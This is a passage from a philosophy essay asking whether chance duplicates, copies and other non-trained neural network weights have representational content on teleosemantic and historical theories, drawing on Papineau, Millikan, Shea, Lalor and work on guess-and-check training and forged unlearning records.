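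Teleosemanticists can give a better reply by appealing to mistakes. Suppose both teams see their networks predict the same illegal move, and each team reports that its network misrepresented a square. A teleosemanticist will accept this report only about the original. The second team could drop the word "misrepresented" and keep every prediction about what the network will do, so its account of the mechanism doesn't depend on a history. But saying that the network got the square *wrong* requires a standard of correctness. Training may supply that standard for the original, but for the duplicate the researchers have to supply it themselves from the rules of Othello.

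## Could such weights arise without training?

Papineau's defence of teleosemantics relies on creatures like Swampman being imaginary. Whether a chance duplicate of a trained network is also imaginary depends on the network's size. Random sampling can find the weights of a tiny network within minutes, but it will never find those of even a small language model. Researchers have also made working networks without ordinary training, and defenders of historical theories have to address those.

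### The odds of an exact match

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units and one output unit can compute it. Each unit multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Counting the constants as weights, each unit has three weights and the network has nine. If each weight is a whole number from −8 to 7, it takes 4 bits, so the network has 36 bits and 2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736 possible settings.

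If training has produced one of these settings, a random string of 36 bits has about a 1 in 69 billion chance of matching it. A computer that drew a billion strings per second would match it after about 69 seconds on average, so a chance duplicate of this network is easy to make.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124.4 million weights. At 16 bits each they come to 1.99 billion bits. To turn a power of 2 into a power of 10, we multiply the exponent by 0.301:

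1.99 billion × 0.301 ≈ 599 million

The chance of a match is therefore about 1 in 10 to the power of 599 million. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a match is about as likely as correctly guessing which atom somebody has in mind 7.5 million times in a row. Faster computers would barely help, because even a machine that made 10³⁰ attempts per second for 10³⁰ seconds would reduce the exponent of 599 million by only 60.

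An ordinary random-number program couldn't produce most of these files, because it calculates its whole output from a starting number, the seed. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2⁶⁴ different outputs. The faulty storage device in the thought experiment would need a physical source of randomness, and even then it would be very unlikely to produce such weights.

### Many settings with the same behaviour

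Matching a network's behaviour is easier than matching its weights, because many settings compute the same function. One way to compute exclusive-or is to have one hidden unit respond when at least one input is 1, another respond only when both are, and the output unit respond to the first without the second. With whole numbers from −8 to 7, there are 140 ways to set up the "at least one" unit, 105 ways to set up the "both" unit and 168 ways to set up the output unit. The two hidden units can also swap places, which doubles the total:

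140 × 105 × 168 × 2 = 4,939,200

At least 4.9 million settings therefore compute exclusive-or, so a random draw has a better than 1 in 14,000 chance of producing one of them. The chance of drawing one particular setting is still 1 in 69 billion.

These networks can also differ internally. In some settings that compute exclusive-or, one hidden unit turns on only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and the other turns on only in the reverse case. Both units are off when the inputs are both 1 or both 0, so a probe of the hidden units couldn't tell these cases apart, although it could in the first design. On a functional-role theory, two networks that behave identically might therefore have different contents. This complication doesn't arise for the chance duplicate, because it has the same weights as the original and so the same inner workings.

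Hidden units can also be reordered in language models without changing the function. Each of GPT-2's 12 layers has a block of 3,072 hidden units, and reordering them along with their connections leaves the function the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. This gives about 10^113,000 equivalent settings of the weights. The chance of hitting any of them is still about 1 in 10^599,000,000, because counting them all lowers the exponent by only about 113,000.

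Many more settings of the weights give *nearly* the same behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by more than a small amount. They used these distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region, and put the chance of randomly sampled weights landing in it at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

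This figure looks inconsistent with the arithmetic for GPT-2. At 16 bits per weight, Pythia 31M has about 500 million bits, so a random string of bits would match it exactly with a chance of about 1 in 10 to the power of 150 million, and an approximate match should be at least as likely as an exact one. But the GPT-2 arithmetic uses random bits, whereas Scherlis and Belrose drew weights from the bell-shaped distribution that developers use before training, which makes weights far from zero very rare. They also counted only the region around one trained setting, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how accurate their estimates are. On either calculation, nobody will find a language model by drawing weights at random.

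### Guess and check

Small image classifiers are different. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether a network needs gradient descent, the usual method of lowering the loss step by step, to do well on new examples. One of their alternatives, "guess and check", draws all the weights at random and tests the network on the training examples. If the network gets any of them wrong, the program draws a completely new set of weights instead of adjusting the old ones.

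Chiang and colleagues applied this to LeNet, an image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, using between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. When they compared networks with similar losses, those that passed the check did about as well on 10,000 new images as those trained by gradient descent. The researchers acknowledge in their slides that gradient descent did much better without that restriction.

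Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang's group had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, which made it stall early. They repeated the comparison with 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. Guess and check reached an average accuracy of 82.8% on new images. Gradient descent reached 83.6% from the large starting weights and 96.3% from standard ones.

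Even so, 82.8% is far better than chance. Coin tosses would label all 16 training images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, but would still be right only half the time on new images. The sampled networks did better because, according to *Neural Redshift* (2024), networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training images usually fits others like them. This tendency depends on the network's architecture, and attempts to reproduce the result with an architecture designed without it failed.

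Peleg and Hein's experiments also show that the chance of matching a network's behaviour can differ greatly from the chance of matching its weights. When they widened their networks, the chance that randomly drawn weights would fit the training images stayed about the same. The chance of drawing any particular set of weights falls enormously with each such widening, because every extra weight adds more bits to match.

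Drawing weights at random until some fit the training images soon becomes too slow as the number of images grows. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore estimated what this guess-and-check method would find without running it. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and used a random walk through the possible settings to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy at sorting new images into ten classes. For a network with 75,958 weights and 30 training images of handwritten digits, they estimated that a typical setting that fit would classify 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also narrowed in most of their other comparisons.

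These results don't extend to language models. Pakman and colleagues say they did not set out to model modern large-scale training, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* calls it an open question whether guess and check generalises in wide and deep networks. Even if it does, someone would first have to draw, at random, a network that fits an enormous body of text.

### Does passing a check give a network functions?

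Guess and check combines chance with selection. Chance alone produces the weights, since the images don't affect the draw, but the procedure keeps the network because it labelled the training images correctly. On Garson's view, functions can come from processes in which some items last longer than others, so the network can have the function of telling 0s from 7s. On a theory that requires earlier copies to have succeeded, it has no function, because there were no earlier copies.

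A check with 16 images leaves the network's function rather vague. If all the 0s contained more ink than the 7s, a network that only measured ink would also pass, and the selection would not determine whether its function was to recognise digits or to measure ink. The check also tests only the network's answers, so any internal pattern that had no effect on them was kept by accident, much as hearts were selected for pumping blood and the sound of the heartbeat came with it.

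Suppose somebody ran guess and check on the exclusive-or network, with a program that drew random strings until one matched the trained original's 36 bits. That string would have a causal link to the original, because the program kept it for matching, so it would not be a chance duplicate. The procedure is a very slow way of copying a file. A chance duplicate has to turn up without anyone selecting it for the match. People could compare the files afterwards, as long as the comparison played no part in producing or keeping the second file.

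### Pruned, compiled and generated weights

Pruning removes connections from a network. Developers normally prune trained networks, but they can also prune a random one, searching for which connections to remove without changing the remaining weights. A large random network can contain a smaller one that performs a task well. There are 2ⁿ ways to keep or remove *n* connections, so the choice of connections can carry a lot of information about the task, even though the random weights carry none.

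Pruning a random network fits historical theories better than ordinary training does, because pruning is a form of selection that keeps some connections and discards others. Papineau accepts similar selection in a developing brain as a source of functions. A connection that was kept because it helped the network recognise a 7 would have the function of helping to recognise a 7, even though its strength was set by chance.

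People can also write a network's weights on purpose. Tracr, a compiler for the type of network used in language models, translates a short program into weights. If the program sorts a list, the network can sort lists without having been trained. Its ability comes from design, since a programmer who knew what sorting is wrote the instructions for it.

Wheeler's appeal to designers extends easily to a compiled network. Standard teleosemantics is harder to extend, because no process selected these weights for their past effects. A teleosemanticist can argue that the network gets its function from the programmer's intentions, which have content because of the programmer's own evolution and learning. The content of the network's states would then derive from the programmer.

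One neural network can also produce the weights of another. Some recent systems take a written description of a task and generate a small set of extra weights that adapts an existing language model to that task. The new weights may never have been trained themselves, but the network that generated them was.

On Millikan's theory, if selection favoured a mechanism because it makes things that do a certain job, then a new thing it makes can *derive* that job as its function, even if nothing quite like it has existed before. A chameleon's skin can have the function of matching a particular background that no chameleon has ever sat on. Generated weights could similarly have a function before anyone uses them, provided that training favoured the generator for making weights that work. This procedure comes closest to giving weights what the chance duplicate lacks, a function at the moment they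 appear.

Design, selection and chance differ in what explains why the weights suit the task. Designed weights suit it because someone made them with the task in mind, and selected weights suit it because they or their predecessors succeeded at it. If weights arise by chance, their fit to the task is a coincidence.

| Procedure | Chance, selection or design | Function on a historical theory |
|---|---|---|
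| Random draw that nobody checks | Chance | None |
| Guess and check | Chance in the draw, selection in the check | Labelling the images correctly, if surviving a check is enough |
| Pruning a random network | Chance in the weights, selection of the connections | Whatever the surviving connections helped the network to do |
| Compiling a program | Design | The programmer's purpose, if intentions can confer functions |
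| Generation by a trained network | Selection of the generator | Derived from the generator's function |

All these classifications are inferences from the theories, and they concern only the weights. People designed LeNet's layers with images in mind, and *Neural Redshift* suggests that guess and check works because of the choice of architecture. A defender of a historical theory could therefore say that even a randomly drawn LeNet has some history relevant to its success. But this history doesn't give the network the function of telling 0s from 7s, because most random draws with the same architecture can't do it.

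### Forged training histories

If the same weights can arise in several ways, examining them may not show how they arose. Research on *machine unlearning* has run into this problem with training data. European law gives people the right to have their personal data deleted, and a company that used the data to train a model may have to remove its influence from the model. Retraining from scratch without the data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the weights until they are close to what retraining would have produced.

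Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that unlearning cannot be defined by how close a model's weights are to those of a model trained without the deleted data, because different training data can produce the same weights. Training usually processes a small batch of examples at a time and adjusts each weight according to the average slope of the loss across the batch. If two examples have slopes of 3 and 5 for one weight, the average is 4. Two other examples with slopes of 2 and 6 have the same average, so they change the weight by the same amount.

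In a real model, the averages must agree for a huge number of weights. Thudi and colleagues looked for substitutes by drawing many random batches from the permitted data and choosing the one whose update came closest to the original update. They call this *forging*. Without changing the model, a company could replace each batch in the training record that contained somebody's data, then present the altered record as evidence that it had never used the data.

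Thudi and colleagues argue that two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so weights that are similar enough are stored as identical numbers. But producing an exact forgery is harder than showing that forgeries exist. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in existing forgeries with the small discrepancies from honestly repeating a training step. These discrepancies arise because computers round sums, and the result can depend on the order of addition. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor could detect them.

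Suliman and colleagues report a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing methods cannot forge a training step exactly. Suliman's group analyzed simple networks and could not rule out that other methods would succeed. Infinitely many batches may produce the same update, but most contain impossible examples, such as images with pixel values outside the permitted range. Suliman's group suspects that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible.

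This makes forgery harder to get away with, but it doesn't allow anyone to read a model's history off its weights. The auditor detects a forgery by repeating the steps in a *record* of training, and the finished weights contain no such record. A chance duplicate would even pass the audit if somebody attached the trained original's genuine record to its file. Every step would check out, and the last one would lead to exactly the weights in the file. The audit can confirm that this training produces these weights, but not that it produced this particular file. (Tests that look for signs of descent between models are a separate matter.)

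If exact forgeries are possible, two real training runs on different texts could end with the same weights, like the imaginary models trained on Earth and Twin Earth. Under a historical theory, the two models might then have different contents. But replacing a single batch would rarely change what a name refers to, because the remaining text would usually contain many other uses of the name.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has unlearned data depends on the procedure used, not on the resulting weights. On historical theories, content depends on history in the same way. In law, it can be reasonable to treat identical weights differently because of their past, since people have rights over their data. But that reason doesn't apply to the question of what a model's states are about.

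### How imaginary are chance duplicates?

For language models, the low odds of trained weights arising by chance support Papineau. A chance duplicate of GPT-2 is possible in principle, but nobody will ever come across one, so a theory based on evidence from the actual world doesn't have to account for it, just as it doesn't have to account for Putnam's twater. Models with forged histories don't change this, because they all had some training.

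The exclusive-or network is a harder case for Papineau, since anyone with a computer can make a chance duplicate of it. A teleosemanticist can reply that such a network doesn't represent anything even when training produced it, because it has nine weights, four possible inputs and almost none of the features that Papineau finds in animals with representations. This seems right, but the reply then depends on how large a network has to be before it represents anything. The larger that size is, the less likely random draws are to produce a counterexample to Papineau's defence.

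Guess and check tests the defence with larger networks. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNet networks that fitted the 16 training images. Each network could already tell most 0s from most 7s before the check selected it. Until then, these were real systems in Swampman's position, with abilities that no selection of their weights explained.

Papineau could treat these networks as marginal exceptions, like heavy water, or deny that sorting two kinds of digit is enough for representation. He could also point out that the researchers kept the networks because they passed a check, which gave them the beginnings of a history of selection almost as soon as they existed. This reply works only if he counts a single check as selection, though it is much less than evolution or a long training run provides. Otherwise, the networks remain actual exceptions for as long as anyone keeps them.

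## Could the duplicate gain content once it is in use?

Davidson thought Swampman needed only time to acquire a causal history with the things around him. A chance duplicate also builds up a history if people use it, since it answers questions, receives replies and may stay in service for years. This use need not change its weights. The theories below concern people, animals and simple machines, so applying them to the duplicate is again an inference.

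### Tasks and where they come from

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops a historical theory on which very recent history can be enough for internal states to have content. In his view, internal states represent things when they help a system perform a task, and an outcome must meet two conditions to be a task of the system.

The first is robustness. The system must produce the outcome across a range of inputs and relevant outside conditions, as a squirrel does when it reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a crater doesn't qualify, because it shakes the same way whatever its situation.

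The second condition is that something has stabilised the outcome or somebody designed the system to produce it. Natural selection and learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome, as can the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival. Shea limits the last of these to organisms because it would otherwise include too much. For example, a leaky gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning them is not the hose's task.

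Design can give a system a task without any stabilisation. A robot built to find a power source and blow itself up has that task on its first run. But the task depends on the designer's thoughts, so Shea sets design aside when explaining where content originally comes from.

### A robot from an earthquake

Shea illustrates the theory with a robot that moves along a line and stops at a place T. One internal quantity, *r*, tracks the robot's distance from the start of the line, and another, *t*, sets the target. The difference between them, δ = *t* − *r*, drives the wheels until it reaches zero. If somebody pushes the robot away from T, it goes back.

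Suppose an earthquake in a workshop accidentally assembles such a robot. A random event then changes *t*, and the robot starts going reliably to a different place. We could call this a failure to reach T or success at a new task, and Shea thinks nothing about the robot makes either description more correct. But if the robot has already recharged at a power source at T, its visits there help explain why it is still moving. If a fault in how it calculates δ now sends it elsewhere, it has failed, and we can say δ misrepresented the robot's distance from T.

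He later compares two accidental machines. Catcher catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so the objects bounce off the edge of its hand. A small internal change would turn Catcher into Misser. When the machines first appear, neither is making a mistake. But once feedback has fine-tuned Catcher's movements, catching is its task, and the same small change would make it fail.

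Shea finds it easier to accept that such machines have no content at first than that a system with no evolutionary history would still have none after a lifetime of learning, which is the standard teleosemantic verdict. He also restricts his claim to simple systems, and allows that a swamp human might represent things immediately because it is conscious or has more sophisticated thoughts. A language model is hard to place because it is far more complex than Catcher but may not be conscious. The verdicts below assume that it belongs with the simple systems.

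### Content within a single act

Brendan Lalor argued in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that a duplicate can gain content even faster. He imagines a replica of himself that appears with a fly buzzing around its head. The replica waves a hand and follows the fly with its eyes, and would stop waving if there were no fly. At the first moment its states aren't about anything, but an instant later feedback from the fly is helping to sustain them, and Lalor thinks this is enough to make them about the fly. He compares the replica to someone who rides a bicycle at the first attempt and is really riding, even though she has hardly had to learn.

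Lalor considers a more generous view that contact with one environment gives Swampman all his contents at once. He rejects it because Swampman could then think about the politician Pat Buchanan without ever having come across him or his name. Swampman has to gain content piece by piece, as each state connects with the right thing.

Lalor's general requirement is a causal reason why a structure continues to exist. Taken literally, this also covers the hole in the gas hose. He could exclude the hole by pointing out that the reason must also bring a creature into harmony with its surroundings, but Shea's list makes it clearer which processes count.

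### Before the first prompt

Suppose two weights files arise by chance. One matches the trained original and answers "Paris" however a user asks for the capital of France. The other differs slightly and always answers "Lyon". The files are like Catcher and Misser. On Shea's theory, neither answer is a mistake before anyone has used the files. On Lalor's view, the files also have no content yet, because they haven't had contact with anything. They could have content at this stage only on theories that don't require a history.

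Shea rejects functions that depend on future benefits, so on his account, predicting that people will find the first file more useful wouldn't give it a function. Almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances, and a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

### The first conversation

Suppose a user asks the duplicate one question, reads the answer and leaves. The duplicate has received no feedback, so it still has no content on Shea's theory. Lalor's argument doesn't help much either. The fly sustained the replica's waving, but the duplicate goes through the same steps, and its file stays on the disk, whether its answer is right or wrong.

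A longer conversation can provide feedback. If the duplicate gives a recipe in cups and the user complains, it may use grams from then on, because the complaint is now part of the text it processes. Shea accepts that learning can take place in a single episode, and his definition doesn't specify where a system must store the effect. Giving quantities in grams could therefore become a task of the duplicate for the rest of the conversation, even though its weights are frozen. The accidental origin of the duplicate's ability to respond to complaints doesn't rule this out, since an accidental monkey's ability to learn is an accident too.

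*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* discusses a related suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) that worked examples in a prompt can give a model a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token. Any function the duplicate gained this way would be narrow and temporary. The complaint about cups would give it a task concerning units but not cakes, and the task would end with the conversation.

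Lalor's argument applies better to a duplicate that edits a computer program and runs tests on it. Test results cause the duplicate to try something else after a failure or continue with the same approach after a partial success. Its states therefore receive feedback from the program, much as the replica's states did from the fly.

### Kept because it is useful

Landau and Keren, following Shea, think that interaction and learning can make up for a missing evolutionary history. A duplicate with frozen weights interacts with people but learns at most within a single conversation. Its operators might keep it running for a year because customers find its answers useful, when they would otherwise have deleted it.

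None of Shea's three forms of stabilisation strictly applies. The duplicate has no ancestors for selection to work on, it isn't an organism, and it has learned nothing, although its operators have learned that it is useful. But Shea's robot isn't an organism either, and he still counts its recharging as stabilisation. In one version of the example, *t* changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, which then fixes *t*. That is a simple form of learning, so it fits his definition. In the other version, recharging only keeps the robot going. If that is enough, giving useful answers could also count as stabilisation when it keeps the duplicate in use. Garson's view is even more favourable to the duplicate gaining content, provided that the operators discard less useful models, because it requires only that some items outlast others.

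Even then, the duplicate wouldn't gain all of the original's contents. Shea points out that when an animal survives because of one thing it does, all its other dispositions survive too. Similarly, if customers ask only about tax and like the answers, the whole file stays in service, including its patterns for chess positions. Only the patterns behind the tax answers helped to keep it there, so only they could gain content. Customers may also prefer reassuring answers to accurate ones. In that case the duplicate's task might be to reassure people, and a false but comforting answer would be a success.

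Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, calls it "a welcome result" that Shea's kind of explanation begins to apply to Swampman once he interacts with his environment. But she doubts that Shea's theory can determine *which* content a state has. For a frog that snaps at a fly, Shea chooses *nutritious flying object* over *small, dark, moving thing*, because the state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains most directly how the frog gets food. Egan replies that the two correlations are equally real, and that favouring the most direct explanation only reflects our preference for simple explanations.

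The duplicate raises the same problem. One of its patterns might correlate with an expense being deductible, with its being listed as deductible in official guidance, and with accountants believing that it is deductible. If Egan is right, a year of satisfying customers wouldn't determine which of these is the pattern's content. She regards content as a convenient gloss on the correlations and internal processes that explain what a system does. A researcher could presumably apply such a gloss to the duplicate as soon as it was in use, before it had built up a history.

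On Shea's theory, the duplicate could gain content more quickly through design, which he extends to existing things that people adopt for a purpose. Someone could use a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating at dusk, and the worm would then have a task that evolution never gave it. Operators who decide to use the duplicate to answer tax questions likewise give it that task, even before any customer uses it. This is the clearest way for a duplicate with frozen weights to gain lasting content on Shea's theory, but the content would derive from what the operators think and want.

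### Further training

If the operators train the duplicate on customers' ratings, it directly meets Shea's condition on learning. Answers that earn good ratings become more likely, and the patterns that produce them gain functions that don't depend on anyone's decision to use the model for a purpose. Functions can also come from learning on Papineau's and Dretske's theories, so the duplicate should then have some content on those theories.

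Some teleosemanticists would disagree. Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander think learning can't start without an evolutionary history, which supplies the basic perceptual abilities it builds on. On this view, Swampman could go through only a replica of learning. Applied to language models, the view would also deny content to the trained original, so it gives no reason to treat the duplicate differently.

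The duplicate may already give the answers that raters like best, in which case training would hardly change its weights. Shea says that feedback can explain why a disposition persists as well as why it arises. Lalor adds that reinforcement doesn't require trial and error, since Swampman may get things right the first time. Training could therefore give content to the duplicate just by reinforcing what it already does.

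If the operators gave the original exactly the same further training, the two models would still have identical weights. But on Shea's theory, the original would have both its earlier contents and the new ones, while the duplicate would have only those it had gained since it appeared.

### Names in the prompt

The duplicate's *words* might come to refer to things much sooner, because users' prompts contain names that already refer. Suppose a user writes that her brother Tomasz is allergic to walnuts and asks for a birthday cake recipe. The duplicate suggests a cake without nuts and adds "Happy birthday, Tomasz". The user's use of "Tomasz" belongs to a causal chain that leads back to her brother, and it caused the duplicate to use the name.

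A causal link isn't enough for reference, because a photocopier can reproduce a name without referring to anyone. The duplicate may also be unable to form the intention that Kripke requires. Koch would let a model's design replace that intention, but the designers of the duplicate's software had no part in producing its weights, which carry the name from the prompt to the answer.

Evans's account, as Grindrod adapts it, is more favourable to the duplicate, because a consumer of a name need only draw on information from the practice of using it. The duplicate uses the information that Tomasz can't eat walnuts to leave them out of the cake. A photocopier can't use information in this way. The duplicate therefore seems to be a consumer of the name "Tomasz" for the length of the conversation. Lalor describes a similar case in which Swampman asks a passer-by for the nearest beech tree and picks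 up the reference of "beech" from the reply.

A name that comes only from the duplicate's weights doesn't refer to anything until the duplicate can borrow its reference from a user. Suppose a user asks who developed the theory of relativity and the duplicate answers "Einstein". Nothing connects this word to Einstein. If the user then asks where Einstein was born, her use of the name refers to him, so the duplicate can borrow that reference in its next answer. But if it answers "Einstein was born in Ulm", the word "Ulm" still comes only from the weights, and the duplicate can't borrow a reference for it until the user mentions Ulm.

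It would be too generous to say that the user's reply makes even the first "Einstein" refer, because people could then make the ant's tracks in the sand refer to something just by discussing them. Grindrod mentions a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can settle what an earlier word referred to. But Grindrod uses it to explain how a word with several possible meanings gets one of them, and the first "Einstein" had no reference at all.

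Users can also settle which community's usage applies. Lalor imagines Swampman in a city where half the people draw the boundary of "blue" differently from the other half. Until he belongs to one group, his use of the word for a borderline shade is neither right nor wrong. The duplicate's weights may likewise fit both the British and the American use of "football", but when a Leeds United supporter prompts it, the British use applies.

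Borrowed reference lasts only as long as the conversation. The frozen weights retain nothing from it, so the duplicate has no link to Tomasz when it talks to the next user. Borrowed reference is also a property of the duplicate's words, and doesn't show that any pattern inside the model has the function of representing him.

### New content without new weights

Suppose the operators ask the duplicate the same question, with the same settings, on its first day and after a year of useful service. It goes through the same activations and gives the same answer. If being useful has given it content by then, the second answer may be true even though the first was neither true nor false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests that we can see a trained model's weights as encoding the functions that training selected it to perform. The weights would not encode functions gained through use, because use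 does not change them.

This is odd, but it isn't a strong objection. A stone can become a boundary marker without changing physically. Anyone who accepts that the trained original and the duplicate differ in content despite having the same weights should also accept that one file's content can change while its weights stay the same. There also doesn't have to be a first true answer, because Shea allows stabilisation to come in degrees.

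A more serious worry is that content ought to explain something, and the new content doesn't explain why the duplicate gives any of its answers. Shea replies that content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails, and that on the first day there was no success or failure to explain. Egan thinks we can explain success by internal structures and their correlations with the world, without mentioning content. But this disagreement affects the trained original just as much.

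The problem is worse if content depends on *why* the operators keep a model. Two chance duplicates could run on separate servers for a year and give the same answers to the same questions. The operators might keep one because customers like its answers, and leave the other running because nobody remembers to switch it off. If being kept for useful answers gives a model content, the first has content and the second doesn't, even though their weights and answers are the same. It is hard to believe that the truth of an answer could depend on why the model was left running.

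The example gives Shea a good reason to limit his survival condition to organisms rather than extend it to models in service. The example is less of a problem for tasks that operators assign deliberately, since content that derives from people's intentions should vary with those intentions. It also does not count against learning, because in learning the feedback acts on the model itself.

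## Does copying the weights carry the content over?

A copied weights file and a chance duplicate can contain exactly the same bits, but only the copy's bits depend on the original's. If training had left one of the original's weights at 0.31 instead of 0.27, the copy would also contain 0.31, while the duplicate would still contain 0.27. This dependence connects the copy to events before it existed, so historical theories can treat the two files differently.

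It is less obvious whether the copy gets all of the original's content. The theories are about organisms, words and manufactured goods, so any conclusions about copied weights are again inferences from them.

### Inherited functions

In rough terms, *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways an item can have a function. It can have one by *reproduction*, which means that it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did a certain job, and that it exists partly because they did it. It can also *derive* its function from the device that made it, as generated weights might. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a lecture handout on Millikan's work, lists three conditions for reproduction: the original and the copy share properties, a law explains why they share them, and the copy's properties causally depend on the original's. A chance duplicate shares the properties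 but meets neither of the other conditions.

A copy of Othello-GPT meets all three conditions. Training kept the pattern for "mine" because it helped the later layers predict legal moves, and the copy's weights have their values because the original's weights had them. On Millikan's theory, the copy can therefore inherit the function before it predicts any moves. The activations aren't copied, because each run produces new ones, but they can derive their functions from the weights, whose function is to produce them.

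Millikan's definition fits the copy better than the trained original, because the original's weights aren't a copy of anything. Philosophers disagree about similar cases in animals, where a new trait develops within one individual's lifetime. Roloff writes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson and Papineau drop the requirement of reproduction, so they can give such traits functions directly. Millikan would instead give them derived functions. The original's weights could derive theirs from the training program, whose job is to produce weights that predict text. On either account, the original has functions to pass on to the copy.

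Copying alone cannot create a function. If an automatic backup program copies every file on a disk, its copy of a chance duplicate has no more function than the duplicate. But if people copied the duplicate because they liked its answers, the copies would reproduce an item that did a useful job, and they would exist because it did that job. On Millikan's rough definition, these copies could have functions that the duplicate lacks, although all the files are identical. The duplicate then corresponds to Peters's first mutant animal, and its copies to the offspring.

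### Magna Carta and the Plymouth Valiant

Copying can also explain why things belong to the same kind. Papineau (2002) contrasts samples of a chemical element, which are alike because they share an inner nature, with printed versions of Magna Carta, which are alike because people copied them all from the same original. Likewise, the name "GPT-2" could apply to any file with certain weights, or only to files that descend from the one OpenAI trained. People usually seem to have descent in mind, as when they call a damaged download a corrupted copy.

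In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen discusses Millikan's comparison of species to a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. For Millikan, a car exactly like a 1969 Valiant doesn't count as one unless it was copied from Chrysler's plan. Matthen points out that copying isn't enough either. Perfect knock-offs sold under the same name still wouldn't be 1969 Plymouth Valiants, because the company's branding matters too.

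Branding doesn't affect function, however. The brake pedal in a knock-off car is still for braking. A stolen copy of a model's weights may not count as the company's product, but its patterns descend from the trained patterns just as a licensed copy's do. If content depends on inherited functions, the stolen copy has it too.

### A copy that never learned

Dretske's theory seems less favourable to copies. It says that an indicator represents something only if the individual's own learning recruited it. A newly copied network hasn't learned anything since its file was created. If the file is the individual, the theory implies that the copy's patterns represent nothing, like the duplicate's.

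One argument for requiring an individual's own learning draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's point about natural selection, which Matthen explains with tigers. If some tigers once had no stripes and starved because their prey could easily see them, selection explains why most tigers are stripy. It arguably doesn't explain why a particular tiger, Benji, is stripy, because he inherited his stripes from stripy ancestors, whatever happened to the others. (Matthen himself has argued that selection does explain Benji's stripes.) By the same reasoning, selection among an animal's ancestors wouldn't explain why this animal behaves as it does, but its own learning would.

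But this argument doesn't count against copied weights. Training changed the original's weights, and the copy received the changed weights. If the original had learned something different, the same copy would behave differently. The original's learning therefore helps explain what the copy does, just as a tiger's learning would help explain how its cubs hunt deer if they could inherit everything it had learned about hunting them.

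Requiring the same physical item to have done the learning would also be far too strict, because no released model would then have content. During training, the weights are in the working memory of many processors, and the training program saves them to disk from time to time. The file that developers release is a copy, and the computers that answer prompts load further copies of it. Under this requirement, the ordinary "trained original" would have no more content than the chance duplicate. Anyone who wants to apply Dretske's theory to released models has to accept that the individual that learned can survive copying.

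### Is the individual a pattern?

The abstract pattern of weights survives copying because there is only one such pattern, however many files contain it. But the chance duplicate contains it too. If the pattern itself is what learned and what has content, then the duplicate shares the original's history, and a historical theory would give no reason to deny the duplicate any of the original's content.

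This result is hard to defend. Training changes which pattern a computer's memory contains, but it doesn't change the pattern itself, just as writing on a blackboard changes the board but not the sentences. One could reply that a pattern has a history indirectly, through whatever happened to the things that contain it. But then, if a duplicate appeared a year before the training run finished, its states would gain content a year later because of events on a machine with no connection to it.

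A pattern can also have conflicting histories, like the weights that the Earth and Twin Earth models share. Two Othello clubs might label the board from opposite corners, so that one club's d3 is the other's e6. If matching transcripts give them identical networks, "d3" still refers to one square in the first club's network and to the opposite square in the second's. A copy of either network can take its reference from the network it was copied from. But the pattern itself has both histories, so it gives no reason to assign the duplicate's "d3" to one square rather than the other.

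A better candidate for the individual is a *lineage*, meaning a trained model and everything that descends from it by copying. A chance duplicate isn't part of the lineage. A lineage is a strange sort of individual because it can split when two groups train their copies separately. Each branch would then keep the shared content and add its own.

### Two files on one disk

A disk could hold two identical weights files, file A copied from the trained original and file B produced by chance. Both output "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. On a historical theory that credits the original with content, A's answer is true and B's is neither true nor false. This difference remains even if the owner forgets which file is which, just as a forged banknote is still forged after someone mixes it up with real ones.

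The case becomes harder if the storage system removes duplicate data. Many systems save space by keeping one set of bits for identical files and making both file names point to it. Suppose the system keeps B's bits and erases A's. Anyone who opens A now gets bits that arose by chance. But if the original's weights had been different, A wouldn't have matched B, the system would have kept both sets, and opening A would have given those different weights. So the result of opening A still depends on the original, while the result of opening B doesn't, because B's bits would have been there anyway.

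The same physical bits are therefore a copy when someone reaches them through A and a chance match when someone reaches them through B. This is a problem for the view that the stored bits themselves have content. It makes more sense to attribute content to the *running instance*, the program with the weights loaded, and to say that its content depends on how it got those weights. The activations also exist only in the running instance. But then two runs could read the same part of the same disk, give the same answer and still differ in content because the user clicked on a different file name, which is even harder to believe than the usual verdict about Swampman.

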